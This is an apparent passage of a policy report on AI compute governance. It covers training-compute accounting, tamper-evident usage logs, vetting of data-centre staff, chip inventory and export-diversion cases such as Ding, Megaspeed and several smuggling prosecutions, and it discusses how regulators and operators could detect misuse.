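| Declared training run, consistent with measurements | 2,300,000 |
| Idle or under repair | 500,000 |
| Unexplained | 400,000 |
| Total | 7,200,000 |

At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed about 1.4 × 10^24 operations in the month's unexplained hours, a seventh of the EU threshold of 10^25. If the same gap appeared every month, the total could pass the threshold in the eighth month, so the operator has to add each month's gap to a running total.

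### Why honest totals differ

A developer normally calculates the size of a training run from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one), with two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^25 operations.

The chips may perform many more operations than the model requires. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass will need, and these can fill the chips' memory. Developers often let the chips discard some of these results and calculate them again later, which is called recomputation. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, an operator declares a training run of 10^25 operations, but its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 because of recomputation. The operator has not lied, because the declared figure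 counts only the operations the model required, while the hardware count includes the repeated ones.

The 50% gap in the example is on the high side. Repeating the entire forward pass once raises the rule of thumb from six operations to eight, an increase of a third, so a 50% gap implies still more redundant work. But a gap can have other innocent causes. A run that crashes has to restart from its last saved copy and repeat the work done since then, and developers may leave short trial runs out of the final figure.

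On the 10,000 H100s above, 10^25 operations would take 29 days and 1.5 × 10^25 would take 44. An operator that based its accounts on the declared figure would find about 3.5 million unexplained chip-hours, almost nine times the gap in the table. It couldn't tell from the total alone whether these hours were spent on recomputation or a second training run.

The simplest remedy is to ask the customer, before the run starts, for both figures and the amount of recomputation it expects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest checking the declared count by calculating it from the model, data and code, or by re-running parts of the program while measuring them. Both methods require access to confidential material. A later section covers re-running work for foreign inspectors.

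The rule must also specify which count applies. Under a limit of 1.2 × 10^25, the run in the example would be allowed by the developer's count but forbidden by the hardware count. The share of peak that a job achieves is ambiguous in the same way. If chips perform 40% of their peak operations and a third of these are repeats, only about 27% of the peak goes into work the model requires, and a developer could truthfully report either percentage.

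### Making a log trustworthy

How much protection a log needs depends on who might want to change it. If only the customer is under suspicion, the operator's own readings are enough, as long as the customer cannot alter them. If the operator is also under suspicion, the regulator has only the operator's word that the readings are accurate. Gargiulo and Kulp stress that a regulator cannot rely on the chip's built-in counters alone, because software under the operator's control reads them.

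Keeping independent records is the cheapest protection against mistaken or falsified logs. For the rental in Oslo, the operator and the Irish reseller each have an allocation log, and each of the reseller's customers has an invoice. If the operator lists 1,000 chips and the reseller accounts for only 700, somebody has made a mistake or is hiding something. The records have to come from companies with different interests, because two printouts from the operator's database will always agree. A company that uses its own chips needs some other outside record, such as the electricity company's.

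A digital signature lets people detect changes to a log entry, but it cannot correct a false reading. The device that takes a reading uses a secret key to calculate a code from it, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the entry came from that device and that nobody has changed it since. Each entry can also include a short fingerprint of the one before it. If an entry is then removed, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

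Rahman and Tajdari want protection against tampering to begin inside the chip. The operator's software should be unable to alter the counters, a key in the hardware should sign every reading, and the monitoring program should start only if a check confirms that it is the approved version. They say engineers still have to build this hardware. Scher and Thiergart describe a related idea in which each chip occasionally saves a signed snapshot of its memory, so that inspectors can later compare it with the training run the operator declared. In 2024 they estimated that this was one to five years away.

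An outside probe like Gargiulo and Kulp's doesn't rely on the operator's software. The auditor would own it, but would need access to the building and probably a continuous presence there to make sure nobody moved it. That is plausible for a few sites with frontier training runs, but out of proportion for a neocloud with 800 H100s.

Logs are also useless if the operator deletes them too early. A regulator may learn about a model only when its developer releases it, perhaps a year after the training, and the American government has five years to pursue an export violation. Simple measurements need little storage. Nine readings a second from each of 10,000 chips, at four bytes a reading, come to 31 gigabytes a day, or about 57 terabytes in five years. But ten million two-byte readings a second from each chip would fill 17 million gigabytes a day.

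Operators can keep short summaries for a long time and detailed recordings briefly. *ARGUS* (2026), a system that continuously traces training jobs on clusters of more than 10,000 chips, already condenses the activity in each period into a summary of a few kilobytes for live monitoring and stores the complete traces elsewhere. However, it runs inside the training jobs, so an operator would need an outside customer's agreement to use it on that customer's jobs.

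### What logs reveal about customers

Even a plain allocation log is commercially sensitive. If a developer's rental jumps from 5,000 chips to 50,000, anyone who sees the log can guess that a large training run has begun and roughly when a new model might appear. Some operators compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents computing to Anthropic and develops its own models. Such an operator needs barriers between the staff who keep the logs and the staff who build models, even if no government asks for the data.

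Usage measurements can reveal something about the model being run, as well as the amount of computing. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings content-agnostic because the classifier never sees the model's parameters or data. But *Energon* (2025) recorded two-minute power traces of language models on an NVIDIA A40, a data centre chip, and found that each model had a distinct pattern, which depended on design features such as the number of layers. Someone with a library of such patterns could identify a customer's model from its power log.

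More detailed logs therefore carry a greater risk, so operators should collect no more detail than a rule requires. The experiments suggest that they often need little detail. Rahman and Tajdari needed only one reading a second, and a building-wide meter exposes much less about any single customer than a probe on every chip.

Operators can also limit what they disclose to regulators. Heim and colleagues suggest sharing only high-level figures unless an investigation requires more. For example, an operator could confirm that a customer stayed below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations without handing over the underlying measurements. Heim and colleagues also want contracts to state exactly what data the operator collects, how it uses the data and where it stores them. At present, operators promise not to look at customers' code or data without permission, except to keep the system working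 or when the law compels them.

Confidential computing might let a customer prove something about its code without showing it to anyone. The H100 and some other processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps code and data secret even from the operator. The hardware can also sign a statement about which program ran there. The video company could use this to prove that its chips ran only an approved ranking program, without revealing the program. In 2024 Heim and colleagues judged that nobody had yet fully tested such methods in commercial use, and that proofs about training were less developed than proofs about finished models.

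The same technology makes ordinary logging harder. When an H100 runs in confidential mode, it switches off its performance counters, because they could leak information about the job. The operator then loses one of its best measurements for compute accounting and depends more on the signed statement. It still has the allocation log and can measure power and network traffic from outside.

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a secure processor beside each AI chip that would issue receipts for the data the chip processed and what it did with them. Software would combine the receipts from many chips into a description of how a model was produced. If the software could not do this, someone from the regulator might have to read the raw receipts. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this person could work in a controlled room, with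 the customer watching, and leave with only what they can remember.

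## Vetting the people who have access

An administrator who keeps an operator's logs can often change them, and a technician who repairs servers can steal a chip. Personnel vetting means checking someone's identity, history and ties before giving them access, to judge whether they are likely to misuse it. If the operator in Oslo wanted to hire a server technician, it would check that her documents are genuine, call her previous employers and ask whether anyone abroad could put pressure on her.

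Vetting is easy to confuse with four other measures. Sanctions screening only compares a technician's name with government blacklists, which software can do in seconds. A security clearance is a government's decision that she may see classified material, and officials can base it on police and intelligence files that a private employer cannot see. Access control determines which rooms she can enter and which computer systems she can use, however trustworthy she is. After she starts work, insider-threat monitoring checks for warning signs such as large downloads or visits to rooms where she has no work to do.

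Britain's protective security agency, NPSA, tells data centres to count not just employees but also contractors, suppliers and even customers as possible insiders. It also warns that people may turn against an organisation years after joining it.

### What an insider could do

A technician could take chips and leave weaker or broken ones in their place, so that a count of the hardware would still be correct. US prosecutors have accused a customs supervisor of doing this to office computers. According to Tom's Hardware's *US Customs supervisor busted for stealing Core i7 CPUs*, investigators found 39 government machines with replaced processors, and a retailer's records showed 16 trade-ins over 14 months, for about $200 each. An H100 is worth more than a hundred times as much. It would also be harder to replace undetected, because monitoring software can read its serial number and a customer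 would notice a slow server.

An administrator could delete the records of hours in which Chinese customers exceeded the remote access rule's threshold. An engineer with access to a model's weights could copy them, since even a trillion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive.

Even an account manager who has no technical skill and never enters the server hall could admit a forbidden customer, by registering the Shenzhen robotics company under the name of a Danish one. The operator's logs would then be accurate except for the customer's name. A customer that already pays $1.1 million a month for 758 H100s could easily afford a bribe.

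### Paragraph 18

BIS set out its staff requirements in paragraph 18 of Supplement No. 10, the annex of conditions for the withdrawn data centre programme. Companies with universal status had to certify that they complied with it, according to JD Supra.

| Person | What the operator had to do |
|---|---|
| Anyone with access to the data centre or its systems | Cover them in a vetting plan |
| Anyone with unescorted access to the data centre | Check them against American sanctions lists |
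| Anyone in that group who had worked for a restricted country's government, military or intelligence service, or for a party on the Entity List or a sanctions list | Exclude them |
| Anyone in that group who had worked for another company headquartered in a restricted country | Examine their continuing ties and obligations |

The operator also had to run an insider-threat programme that followed a guide from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

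BIS set no time limit on past employment and made no exception for conscripts. A Russian engineer who did a year of compulsory service at 18 and later emigrated could therefore have entered the server hall only with an escort. The paragraph doesn't cover debts, drug use or criminal convictions. The US nuclear regulator's clearance criteria, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), include criminal convictions, heavy drinking and past security breaches, because they are meant to assess judgement as well as loyalty.

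BIS never enforced paragraph 18, so nobody knows how well it would have worked. According to National Law Review's summary, the duties in the replacement rule concern chips and customers rather than staff.

### A contractor, a technician and a dual national

Suppose an engineer at a company in Manila maintains the Oslo operator's job scheduler remotely. He has full administrator rights, so he could raise the cap on Chinese accounts or erase part of the allocation log. The operator's vetting plan had to cover him because he has access to its systems. But the sanctions check and the employment tests applied only to people with "unescorted access to the VEU data center", which most naturally means access to the building.

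BIS partly closed this gap by requiring a NIST control under which operators monitor whether outside contractors meet security requirements, but the operators set those requirements themselves. The October 2024 version of the programme had asked applicants how they governed "physical and logical access", according to Export Compliance Daily, but only for employees.

American nuclear plants have a clearer rule for contractors. Under the regulations in the eCFR, a plant may rely on a contractor's own screening programme, but only the company that holds the plant's licence can grant unescorted access. The Oslo operator could likewise rely on a contractor's screening but grant administrator accounts itself. It could also give the engineer in Manila a digital escort by having an employee approve each session and watch what he does.

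The outcome of vetting a technician who once worked for a Chinese cloud company depends on which company it was. Huawei, for example, has been on the Entity List since 2019. Read literally, paragraph 18 excludes anyone who has worked for Huawei's cloud business, whether as an engineer or a canteen worker, even if they left in 2015, before the listing. If the company is not on a list, the operator has to look into the technician's remaining ties, such as shares in her old employer, a loan from it or a husband who still works there. The operator would have to rely heavily on her own account, because a Chinese company has little reason to answer a foreign competitor's questions, and she could leave the job off her CV altogether.

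The headquarters test also leads to odd results. A receptionist at a Chinese bank's London branch would need further vetting, but an engineer who spent ten years in Microsoft's Beijing office arguably would not, because Microsoft is an American company.

Paragraph 18 has no nationality test. A citizen of both the United States and China who has worked only for American companies would face no extra checks, while a Norwegian who spent two years at a Chinese software company would. Nationality did matter for managers and owners, since BIS could consider counterintelligence concerns about their links to nationals of a restricted country. It also matters in another part of the EAR, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. For a dual national, BIS looks at the most recent citizenship or permanent residence. The release rule could affect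 an engineer who needs chip design documents, but would rarely affect a technician who replaces servers.

The argument for a nationality test is that China's intelligence law obliges citizens to assist its agencies, and that officials can threaten an employee's family. Asking about continuing ties to China tests for this danger more directly, because officials can threaten relatives in Shanghai whatever passport the employee holds. Dual nationals sometimes steal secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a 46-month sentence for Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China who took more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection technology. One conviction doesn't show how often dual nationals steal secrets, or whether they do so more than anyone else.

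### Insider cases up to 2026

The best-documented case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer. He moved to the United States in 2010 and worked for several Silicon Valley companies before Google hired him in 2019, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* dates his first upload of confidential files to 21 May 2022. The files described the chips, networks and software of Google's AI data centres. Around June 2022, he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up.

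Nothing in Ding's reported career would have triggered paragraph 18's employment tests. The job offer and the thefts came three years after Google hired him, when a check made at hiring would have been long out of date. Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, an intern used his badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office. The door log would have shown him at work, but Google might have noticed the mismatch if it had compared the log with the location of his logins.

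A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. His lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge then sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, and Ding is appealing. The State Department has since imposed sanctions on his business network, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Sanctions screening might therefore catch his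 companies now, more than four years after the first upload.

An OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room. OpenAI found the device on 30 September 2026. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, cameras had recorded the engineer about six times near the room, which he was not authorised to use, and OpenAI then installed a camera inside that filmed him checking behind the television. The company says it has no indication that he took model weights, source code or customer data. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. He is a Saudi national, but a background in Saudi Arabia would not have counted against him under paragraph 18 because it is not a restricted country.

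A false identity can defeat a background check. In 2025 the cybersecurity company Exabeam hired a remote worker who had passed a technical test, a video interview and the usual checks. He was a North Korean with a stolen identity and forged documents, according to TechTarget's *How AI caught a malicious North Korean insider at Exabeam*. Exabeam cut off his laptop on his first day, after an intelligence feed linked his username to earlier North Korean activity. Exabeam credits its own AI product with piecing together the rest, but an impostor who had used a new username might have lasted longer. The US government identified more than 300 US companies that unknowingly hired such workers between 2020 and 2022, according to Epstein Becker Green's *How Employers Can Protect Against AI-Enabled Candidate Fraud*.

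Monitoring or a later investigation, rather than hiring checks, exposed the insider in the two cases at AI companies and the one at Exabeam. This comparison slightly understates the value of vetting, since applicants whom a company turns away don't make the news. None of the three insiders was a technician or administrator at a company that rents out AI chips, so there is little direct evidence about the staff paragraph 18 was mainly for. Paragraph 18 also would not have covered sales staff without access to a data centre, such as the Supermicro sales manager whom prosecutors charged with smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro employees accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware* (2026).

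### Why most of the people flagged are honest

Hostile employees are rare, so vetting has the same problem with false alarms as bank reports and workload classification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has 2,000 staff, two of whom are hostile, and that its check catches 90% of hostile people and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones.

hostile people flagged: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8

honest people flagged: 1,998 × 0.05 = 99.9

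The check has wrongly flagged about 100 people and correctly flagged two. If the operator dismissed them all, it would lose 5% of its staff, nearly all of them innocent. The check also has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two hostile people.

A 20-hour follow-up investigation of each person would take about 2,040 hours, or roughly one investigator's working year, which a large operator can afford. If the investigation is as accurate as the first check and makes unrelated mistakes, it leaves about five honest people and 1.6 hostile ones on the list. That ratio is much better, but the chance that at least one hostile person gets through rises to 34%, because each now has two chances to pass. The two stages will probably also make some of the same mistakes, since a well-made false identity may pass both and an honest employee with family in Tianjin may look suspicious in both.

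Vetting probably catches fewer than 90% of hostile employees. SC Media's *How to develop a proactive insider risk program* describes personal traits as weak predictors of malicious acts, which tend to happen when those traits combine with pressures such as debt or job loss. Nobody can measure the true detection rate without knowing how many hostile employees the checks missed.

Requiring two people for every sensitive task can achieve more than a better questionnaire. If two of an operator's 2,000 employees are hostile and the operator assigns partners at random, each has a 1 in 1,999 chance of being paired with the other. The partner has to understand the work well enough to notice something wrong, and the employee must not be able to choose or bribe a partner.

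### Reliability programmes and AI security standards

Nuclear sites and some laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens use reliability programmes, which keep reassessing a person's health, behaviour and judgement after the first check. Their record is mixed. In 2014 somebody drained the oil from a turbine at the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium, causing more than $100 million in damage. Investigators suspected an insider but never identified one. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US army scientist who died before any trial, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that his medical records contained ample grounds to deny him a clearance, but the army had not followed them up.

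In 2009 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a formal national reliability programme for pathogen work, partly because there was little evidence that such programmes stop insiders. This lack of evidence doesn't show that they fail, since nobody can count the people they deter. But operators shouldn't expect nuclear-style vetting to come close to the 90% detection rate in the example above.

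The most widely used security scale for AI comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and level 5 as protection for a state's priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were between levels 2 and 3. According to a RAND newsletter, steps developers can take right away include reducing the number of people who can access weights and starting insider-threat programmes.

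*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for level 5, goes much further than paragraph 18. It divides staff into five groups according to what they can reach. The lowest group gets basic checks. People in the top two groups are interviewed, as are their references, and investigators verify the interviews. Only people in the top group may enter the most protected areas without an escort, and they have to work in pairs. BIS, by contrast, set the same tests for everyone with unescorted access, whatever their job.

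The draft is meant to withstand state operations with budgets up to $1 billion, and Thiergart and colleagues do not say whether any private company can vet its staff well enough for that. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which covers research secrets rather than weights, reserves intensive vetting for its two highest levels and warns of major trade-offs for the organisation. A neocloud that rents out 800 H100s and stores no frontier model has little reason to vet its staff that intensively. It would gain more from having two people approve each new customer, which would make it harder for a bribed account manager to accept a prohibited customer.

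Official American guidance still lags on vetting. Guo and Tomlinson's (2026) *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, leaves personnel to a separate initiative. Experts do not seem to regard vetting as the most urgent gap, either. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) include it in the agenda they set out in *AI Security Priorities*, but more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other specialists did not rank it among the ten most important areas.

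### Discrimination, employment law and staffing

Vetting for ties to China will mostly affect people of Chinese origin, even if nobody asks about nationality, because they are the most likely to have worked for Chinese companies or to have relatives in China. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after critics accused it of treating such people as suspects. Asking about employment history instead of nationality makes the test more relevant but doesn't remove the problem. Operators can reduce it by asking every applicant the same questions and treating a flag as a reason to talk to the person rather than dismiss them.

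Operators can also let people appeal vetting decisions, which paragraph 18 did not require. The US Energy Department offers an administrative review to people it may refuse a clearance, including contractors, according to the eCFR. The US nuclear regulator's appeal panel has three members, two of whom must come from outside the security field, according to the eCFR. An operator could set up a similar panel at very little cost.

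Monitoring employees after hiring raises its own objections. The Seattle Times' *Your bosses could have a file on you* describes software that tracks employees' credit reports, arrests and marital status, and whether their emails are becoming more irritable. The science behind such assessments is not always settled. An operator doesn't need most of this information to protect its chips. Badge records, administrator commands and large file transfers are more directly related to the acts it wants to prevent, and two of the three would have been relevant in Ding's case.

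Many of the data centres BIS wanted to cover are in countries where employers have less freedom to investigate staff. European data protection law, which also applies in Norway, generally allows a company to handle criminal records only under official control or where European or national law authorises it. A condition in an American approval letter does not provide that legal authority. The host government could pass a law authorising the checks or carry them out itself, but the operator would then depend on that government's willingness and competence. Local law may also prevent the operator from dismissing an existing employee who fails a new check, though the operator can usually move that person to a job without unescorted access.

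Finding qualified staff is the more practical difficulty. The Straits Times reports that AI companies pay most counter-intelligence specialists between $200,000 and $500,000 a year, and that demand exceeds supply. A small operator can't easily match those salaries, and each person it excludes leaves it with fewer technicians to choose from. It could share a vetting service with other operators and limit the number of people who need unescorted access, though escorting the others also takes staff time.

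Money does not stop senior managers from overruling the people responsible for vetting. "Security teams don't have a veto," a recruiter told The Straits Times. A chief executive who wants to keep a doubtful customer can order an exception without needing access to the servers.

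## Tracking hardware from delivery to disposal

Many people whom the operator never vets could tamper with a server or steal it, including freight handlers, customs brokers, repair technicians and scrap dealers. "Supply-chain monitoring" can mean guarding against either tampering or theft, but the two need different checks. Buying only from trusted makers helps keep spyware out of network switches, for example, but an operator also needs to account for every chip to detect smuggling.

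### Keeping untrusted equipment out

BIS set out its vendor bans in paragraph 3 of the withdrawn Supplement No. 10. Operators had to show they did not depend on AI chips or advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in restricted countries. They could not use anything on the Federal Communications Commission's list of equipment that threatens national security, which includes Huawei's network gear and Hikvision's cameras. They also had to obey the Commerce Department's bans on particular foreign technology, such as its 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky.

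The test for chips and network equipment was where the maker had its headquarters, so an American company's switch passed even if it was made in Shenzhen, and a Chinese company's switch failed even if it was made in Europe. A Chinese company's cooling controller usually passed too, because it is neither an AI chip nor networking equipment, even though it may have its own software and a network connection. BIS did not define a "dependency". An old Huawei switch in a storeroom probably wasn't one, but it is less clear whether a switch that carried only the staff's email was.

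These bans address the risk that a manufacturer builds a weakness into its own product, perhaps on its government's orders. Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer that lets staff restart the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main processors are off. Someone who altered the controller's software might be able to copy a customer's model or falsify the usage logs, and reinstalling the server's operating system would not remove the alteration.

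Someone can also alter a trusted maker's product on its way to the buyer, and a vendor ban doesn't prevent that. In the best-documented example, US National Security Agency staff intercepted boxed routers, fitted them with surveillance implants and sent them on, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The evidence for a more famous case is much weaker. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that Chinese spies had hidden tiny chips on Supermicro's server boards, but Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board.

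An operator can check the software on a new server against the maker's digital signature. An extra component on the circuit board is harder to find, because someone has to compare the board with a known good one. BIS asked for "anti-tampering measures" during shipment but did not say how closely operators should inspect servers on arrival.

Chinese AI chips are a legal risk even without the vendor bans. Morrison Foerster report that BIS, in guidance from May 2025, presumes that dealings in certain China-linked AI chips violate American export controls. An operator in Oslo that installs Huawei's Ascend chips could therefore face enforcement action from BIS.

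### One server, from factory to shredder

Suppose the Oslo operator orders 100 servers, each with eight H100s, from a factory in Taiwan. At the $25,000 a chip assumed earlier, each server contains $200,000 worth of chips and fits on a trolley.

Paragraph 16 required the operator to agree a shipment security plan with its chip provider. The plan had to include "validated" shipping companies, a term BIS left undefined, and a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the goods. In practice, the factory would note the serial numbers of the server and its eight chips, close the crate with a numbered seal and have the freight company sign for it. The airline, customs broker and lorry driver would each sign in turn, noting the time and seal number. If the crate reached Oslo with a different seal, the record would show who had the crate when the seal changed. An unexplained two-day stop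 in a warehouse would also be a reason to open the crate.

BIS made the operator responsible for the chips while they were still in transit to it. The operator had to report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days, but it is unclear from the paragraph whether that period starts with the incident or with its discovery. Either way, a stolen server can be running in another country within a week, well before the report is due.

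The operator also had to inspect the delivery and take an inventory. Counting the crates would reveal a missing one, and reading the server labels would reveal a substitution unless someone had moved the labels too. The best check is to switch on each server and verify the identity of its chips electronically. Recent AI chips contain a secret key, so the inspector can choose a new random number and have each chip sign it, producing a signature that can't be faked by copying labels or serial numbers.

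After installation, the inventory has to link each chip's serial number to a server, a position in a rack and the server name in the allocation log. The operator can then repeat the electronic check every week. If a customer controls all the software on a rented server, the operator may need the customer's permission to run the check or have to wait until the rental ends.

Repairs make the inventory much harder to keep accurate. Meta reported in 2024 that faulty H100s had interrupted a training run 148 times in 54 days. The run used 16,384 chips, so that rate is equivalent to about 6% of the chips a year. Some of those chips may have needed only a restart, but an operator with 10,000 chips could still plausibly send several hundred a year for repair, and a dishonest manager could write off 100 working chips as broken along with them. The operator should check every write-off against the manufacturer's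 record of returned chips. Broken chips also need guarding, because Chinese repair shops will fix them.

Tracking is probably weakest at resale. The export rules apply to a five-year-old H100 as they did when it was new. The Oslo operator could sell its old servers to a Dutch university without a licence, but would need one to sell them to the Dutch branch of a Chinese group. A broker may offer the best price and decline to name the final buyer. The operator can insist on a name and a delivery address, but after the sale it has little power to find out whether the servers stay there.

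Under paragraph 17, operators needed "verifiable" procedures for wiping and disposing of chips. Wiping matters most for the server's drives, since an H100's main memory loses its contents when the power is off. BIS wanted the disposal procedures to ensure that discarded chips didn't end up in prohibited uses or put a company over its location caps, though it did not require operators to destroy them. Without such procedures, the cloud company that was allowed 28,000 H100s in Malaysia could have declared half of them scrap, kept them running under another company's name and imported 14,000 more.

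If the operator destroys a chip, one employee should read its serial number while another watches it go into the shredder, and the recycler's certificate should list the same number. A certificate for "800 kilograms of electronic waste" doesn't show which chips were destroyed. At an assumed resale price of $10,000 per used H100, shredding 800 of them gives up $8 million.

American law still forbids data centre operators from passing their chips to banned buyers, but it no longer prescribes how operators should track the chips.

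### Diversion cases in 2025 and 2026

In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments said that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six semiconductor smuggling investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Most of what follows comes from charges, which a court may reject.

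In three of the 2025 cases that Morrison Foerster summarise, the chips allegedly went through front companies and warehouses, with no real data centre at the end of the declared route:

- **Operation Gatekeeper** concerned exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of chips. Prosecutors say that a network used buyers who posed as the real customers, and that people in American warehouses replaced the maker's branding and described the goods as adapters. One defendant has pleaded guilty and had received more than $50 million from China.
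- **Janford Realtor**, a Florida company with no legitimate role in the chip industry, allegedly bought chips under fake contracts with users in Malaysia and Thailand. Nearly $4 million arrived from China.
- **ALX Solutions**, a Californian company, allegedly sent chips through freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia and named those freight companies as the final users. Its founders had set it up 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips.

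An operator's duties cannot directly expose a scheme that involves no operator. Those duties would have helped if the supplier had refused to ship until a real data centre agreed a shipment plan, and had then asked that data centre to confirm the serial numbers on arrival. An estate agency could not have inspected the delivery itself because it has no server hall. BIS's May 2025 guidance also told suppliers to check whether a buyer has enough power and cooling for its order. The 800 H100s bound for Oslo draw more than half a megawatt, so a buyer with an ordinary office power supply cannot be planning to run them. An official check worked in the ALX case, where the company failed a BIS visit in Singapore meant to confirm where the chips had gone.

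Cases involving server makers are larger. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This case involves the Supermicro sales manager, and press reports put the hardware at $2.5 billion. Prosecutors allege that the smugglers set up non-working replicas for inspectors to see after the real servers had gone. Asking each chip for a signed reply would have exposed the replicas, which have no key to sign with, but counting servers or reading their labels would not have.

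Servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly turned up in Shanghai, and in late November 2026 their Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped them to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* does not identify who moved them. Gigabyte could evidently trace the servers to a buyer, but only after someone had found them. A weekly inventory at the Malaysian site would have revealed the loss within days if the customer was a victim, but if the customer was involved, only an inventory that someone else could check would have revealed it.

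### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed International, a Singapore data centre company, is harder to judge because it had real sites and customers. According to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*, it bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment, a figure from Bloomberg's review of trade records, and rented much of it to Alibaba. Renting chips to a Chinese company outside China does not require smuggling them into the country, so Alibaba's use of the chips is not evidence that any left Southeast Asia.

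The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later testified that Nvidia staff had visited a site in Malaysia and had not been allowed to open certain boxes there. Also in June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.

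BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. The listing cites a risk of diversion. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that nobody has established that diversion took place, and Megaspeed calls itself a lawful business. Alibaba says BIS was wrong to list its Singapore unit, Apex. Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, but BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company poses a risk, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction.

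The boxes in Malaysia may have held spare servers, or nothing. If the operator had been required to keep an inventory of serial numbers, and the supplier or BIS had been allowed to open any box, they could have settled the question quickly. These rules would also have let an innocent operator show where its chips were. Without them, Nvidia could stop future sales but could not find out what had happened to the equipment it had already sold.

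Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," he said (Business Today, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*). He also said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

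Jensen Huang's admission matters mainly because he had long said the opposite. In May 2025 he told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and he later said that Nvidia had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world and found none. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition, who argues that Nvidia could have tracked its chips properly and still missed diversion by a sophisticated customer. That is plausible, particularly if a customer knew when inspectors were coming, but it also means that finding no diversion in the sampled data centres was never good evidence that none was happening.

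Huang said the losses occurred with "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia mostly sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres. He said Nvidia sees very little beyond its direct customers. The data centre operator is often the only company that can say whether a chip is still in the data centre.

Nvidia's own controls may also have been poor. After its general counsel, Tim Teter, testified behind closed doors, the Republican congressman Brian Mast said the company's controls were probably those of a maker of video game chips, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The public cannot check Mast's description until Congress releases a transcript. Nvidia has reportedly tightened its controls since, by sending inspectors to customers, phoning them to check that they were genuine businesses, and cutting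 its list of approved buyers by more than half, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia*.

Employees who pack or relabel servers know things that an inventory would not show. A bill that has passed the Senate would pay them 10% to 30% of any fine their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a fine of about $252 million, the amount Applied Materials paid, the reward would be $25 million to $76 million.

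### How many chips

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so every estimate is extrapolated from known deals. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the low estimate is 13 times the number of H100s needed to exceed the threshold in the remote access rule.

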